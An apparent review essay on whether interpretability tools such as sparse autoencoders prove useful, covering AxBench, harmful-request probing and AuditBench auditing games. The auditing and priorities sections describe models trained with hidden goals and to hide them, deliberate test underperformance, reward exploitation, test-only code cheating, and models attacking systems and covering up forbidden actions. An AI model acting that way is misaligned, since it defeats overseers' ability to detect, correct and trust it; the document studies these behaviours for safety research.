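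These results are limited as outcome experiments. Some of the eight measures only diagnose known faults in SAEs, and simple methods beat SAEs on several of the practical ones. Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing gender bias only in the larger of the two language models. A measure built around a task can also be a poor indicator of an SAE's quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that developers who rely on a noisy measure will adopt changes that don't help and miss some real improvements. It audits six of the SAEBench evaluations using a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features, to compare each score with the SAE's true quality. The usual scores need the same check, because Korznikov and colleagues found earlier that SAEs could reconstruct artificial data well while recovering few of its true features.

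### Recognising a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from descriptions of existing SAE features. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods had to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

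The second task was steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. While the model answered ordinary instructions, the researchers added the direction that each method associated with the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that is all about the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but ignores the instruction scores 0.

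| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns detection and steering together. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. The method in the third row subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

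The two SAE rows come closest to Fraser and Marcu's experiment, because they differ only in how the feature was chosen. Choosing it with labelled texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A linear probe was excellent at detection but almost useless for steering. Across the eight methods that used a direction inside the model for both tasks, the rank correlation between the published average scores for detection and steering is only 0.29.

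This makes sense because an SAE uses one set of weights to decide whether a feature is active and another to add the feature back into the activations. Wu and colleagues used the first set for detection and the second for steering, so accurate detection shows little about what happens when researchers amplify the feature. Liu and colleagues found the same mismatch between what activates a feature and what it makes the model write.

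Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect poor concept descriptions. They took their concepts from automatic descriptions, which tend to be about individual words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection task may also have been too easy. Counting words did almost as well as the better SAE feature, probably because texts that a language model writes about a concept repeat the same vocabulary.

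A later reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to the larger Gemma model, with labels from several Stack Exchange forums, and publishes all the generated texts so readers can check the ratings. If SAEs do better with these labels, their rank in the original comparison depended partly on where the concepts came from, much as an alignment program's rank depended on the reference.

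### Spotting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect users who ask a model for something harmful. They chose this task because other people cared about the result and they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

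They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test requests used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) that did not appear in training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

Linear probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it and also worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

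Linear probes did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The reconstruction seems to leave out information about harmful intent, and an overall reconstruction score can't show which information is missing. Smith and colleagues also tried resetting some of an SAE's features before training it on chat data. This could lower its description scores, yet the SAE still got better at detecting harmful requests. They treat this result cautiously because the extra training was short and the reset features may not have finished learning.

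The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues discover that harmful and harmless requests in the training set differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have put the SAEs at a slight disadvantage, since the linear probes might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. But the researchers think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

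Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong simple method. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but the researchers suspect that reconstruction is a poor guide to performance on such tasks. They also note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that the earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, each came from a detailed study of a single example, and that some of these studies had weaker comparisons than others.

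None of this rules out other uses, as both groups say. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE learns features without labels and might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Tasks with known concepts therefore don't test what may be an SAE's main advantage. The most relevant test is one in which the user has to find an unknown problem.

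### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In the other, ordinary access to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Human games are expensive, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

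Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most runs. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

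| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixing how the answer begins, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

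The best tools worked only with the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, for example, the model continues plain text without the usual chat format, and may reveal something it has learned to hide in conversation. SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped greatly with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, where successful runs rose from one out of 16 to eight out of 16. But three other tools found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

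To develop the tools with fewer resources, Sheshadri and colleagues also scored them without an auditor. One test gave a tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another measured how often a single output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the auditor, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

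Sometimes the auditor barely used a good tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own prompts for text completion, it never tried the tool. It could also fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE features correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool could also be misleading. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

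In the programming case, the description of the model's activity was relevant and probably accurate, but it didn't help this user. Similarly, Vilar and colleagues found that a correct link stopped a translation system from extracting a useful phrase. A more capable user or system might have benefited in both cases, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as auditors improve. Haiku 4.5 was small even among the models available when they ran the audits.

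The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. When the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing, tools that look inside the model raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they made the auditor slightly worse. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. A ranking of tools on one kind of planted flaw is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another. It is even weaker evidence for flaws that arise by accident, because deliberate training on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to find.

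A newer method has done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Auditors with these descriptions outperformed those using other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Anthropic also used the descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

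Here, a reconstruction score may be a useful guide. In all three models tested, the descriptions became more informative during training, even though the training rewards only reconstruction. But the two language models learn together, so they could come to use a phrase in a sense that no human reader would guess. The description would then be misleading even though the reconstruction was good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they checked their main examples with independent methods.

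### Changes of direction at two companies

In response to their results and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, but argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), the same DeepMind team announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and judging its progress by experiment.

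Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team wrote that it had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

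Part of the reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But Lindsey also stresses that the need for interpretability has grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more of what goes wrong. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

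Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them alongside other safeguards is sensible while their accuracy is uncertain, because a monitor can add to those safeguards even if it misses many problems.

### Why one outcome score won't do

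Alignment researchers disagreed about which links were best for translation, but they mostly agreed on BLEU as the measure of success. BLEU had faults, but they were the same for everyone. Interpretability has no equivalent agreed measure. On AxBench, subtracting average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept but far worse than prompting at getting a model to produce one. Karvonen and colleagues reject combining their eight measures into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and the result would hide what an SAE does badly.

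The evidence that scores fail to predict usefulness is also weaker than it was for alignment. SAEBench has enough SAEs to calculate how well reconstruction correlates with the other measures, as Fraser and Marcu did for alignment scores and BLEU, but it mainly compares rankings of SAE types. DeepMind's main result is that linear probes beat SAEs, which could be true even if the SAEs with the best scores were also the most useful.

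Another difference is that readers can judge a translation without knowing where its phrases came from, so they lose nothing if bad links happen to produce a good one. An explanation of a model usually makes a claim about that model, and the claim can be false even when the explanation is useful. The imaginary heat-maps that highlight punctuation whenever a system is wrong are an extreme case, but DeepMind's linear probes raise the same issue in practice. The probes detect harmful requests very well, but Smith and colleagues don't know whether the model represents harmful intent as a single concept or whether the probes combine many other signals, though someone who only wants to block harmful requests may not need to know.

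### Judging by usefulness or by accuracy

One reason to judge interpretability by its usefulness is that nobody has a reference list of a language model's true features, and Smith and colleagues doubt that one exists. A practical task has an answer that doesn't depend on the explanation, and comparing interpretability tools with simple methods keeps researchers from overrating the tools, as Kantamneni and colleagues found. An incomplete explanation can also be enough. For example, researchers may not need to identify every feature correctly to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

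But researchers can measure usefulness only where they can check the outcome, as when they label harmful requests or plant flaws in models. They worry most about cases where nobody knows the answer. To trust a tool in those cases, they need a reason to think that whatever made it work in the tests will still apply, and evidence that the tool describes the model correctly would be one such reason. A tool that succeeds because planted flaws leave obvious traces could fail without warning on a flaw that developed another way.

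Usefulness also depends on the user. An SAE feature that meant nothing to Haiku 4.5 might reveal the answer to a better auditor, so a failed audit is not enough to reject an explanation. Accuracy tests have their own problems, as the disputes over ablation and the many valid circuits for XOR show, but their results don't depend on how skilfully someone uses the explanation.

For a well-defined job with a reliable measure of success, the simplest tool that works is the right choice, so a linear probe should replace an SAE that it outperforms. That reasoning doesn't apply to the investigations Lindsey describes. If a model attacks a real company's computers, a monitor only has to raise the alarm, but investigators need to know whether the model thought the attack was part of a test or knew it was real, because the two call for different remedies. A convincing but false explanation could lead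 them to fix the wrong thing, so an explanation has to be accurate to be useful to them.
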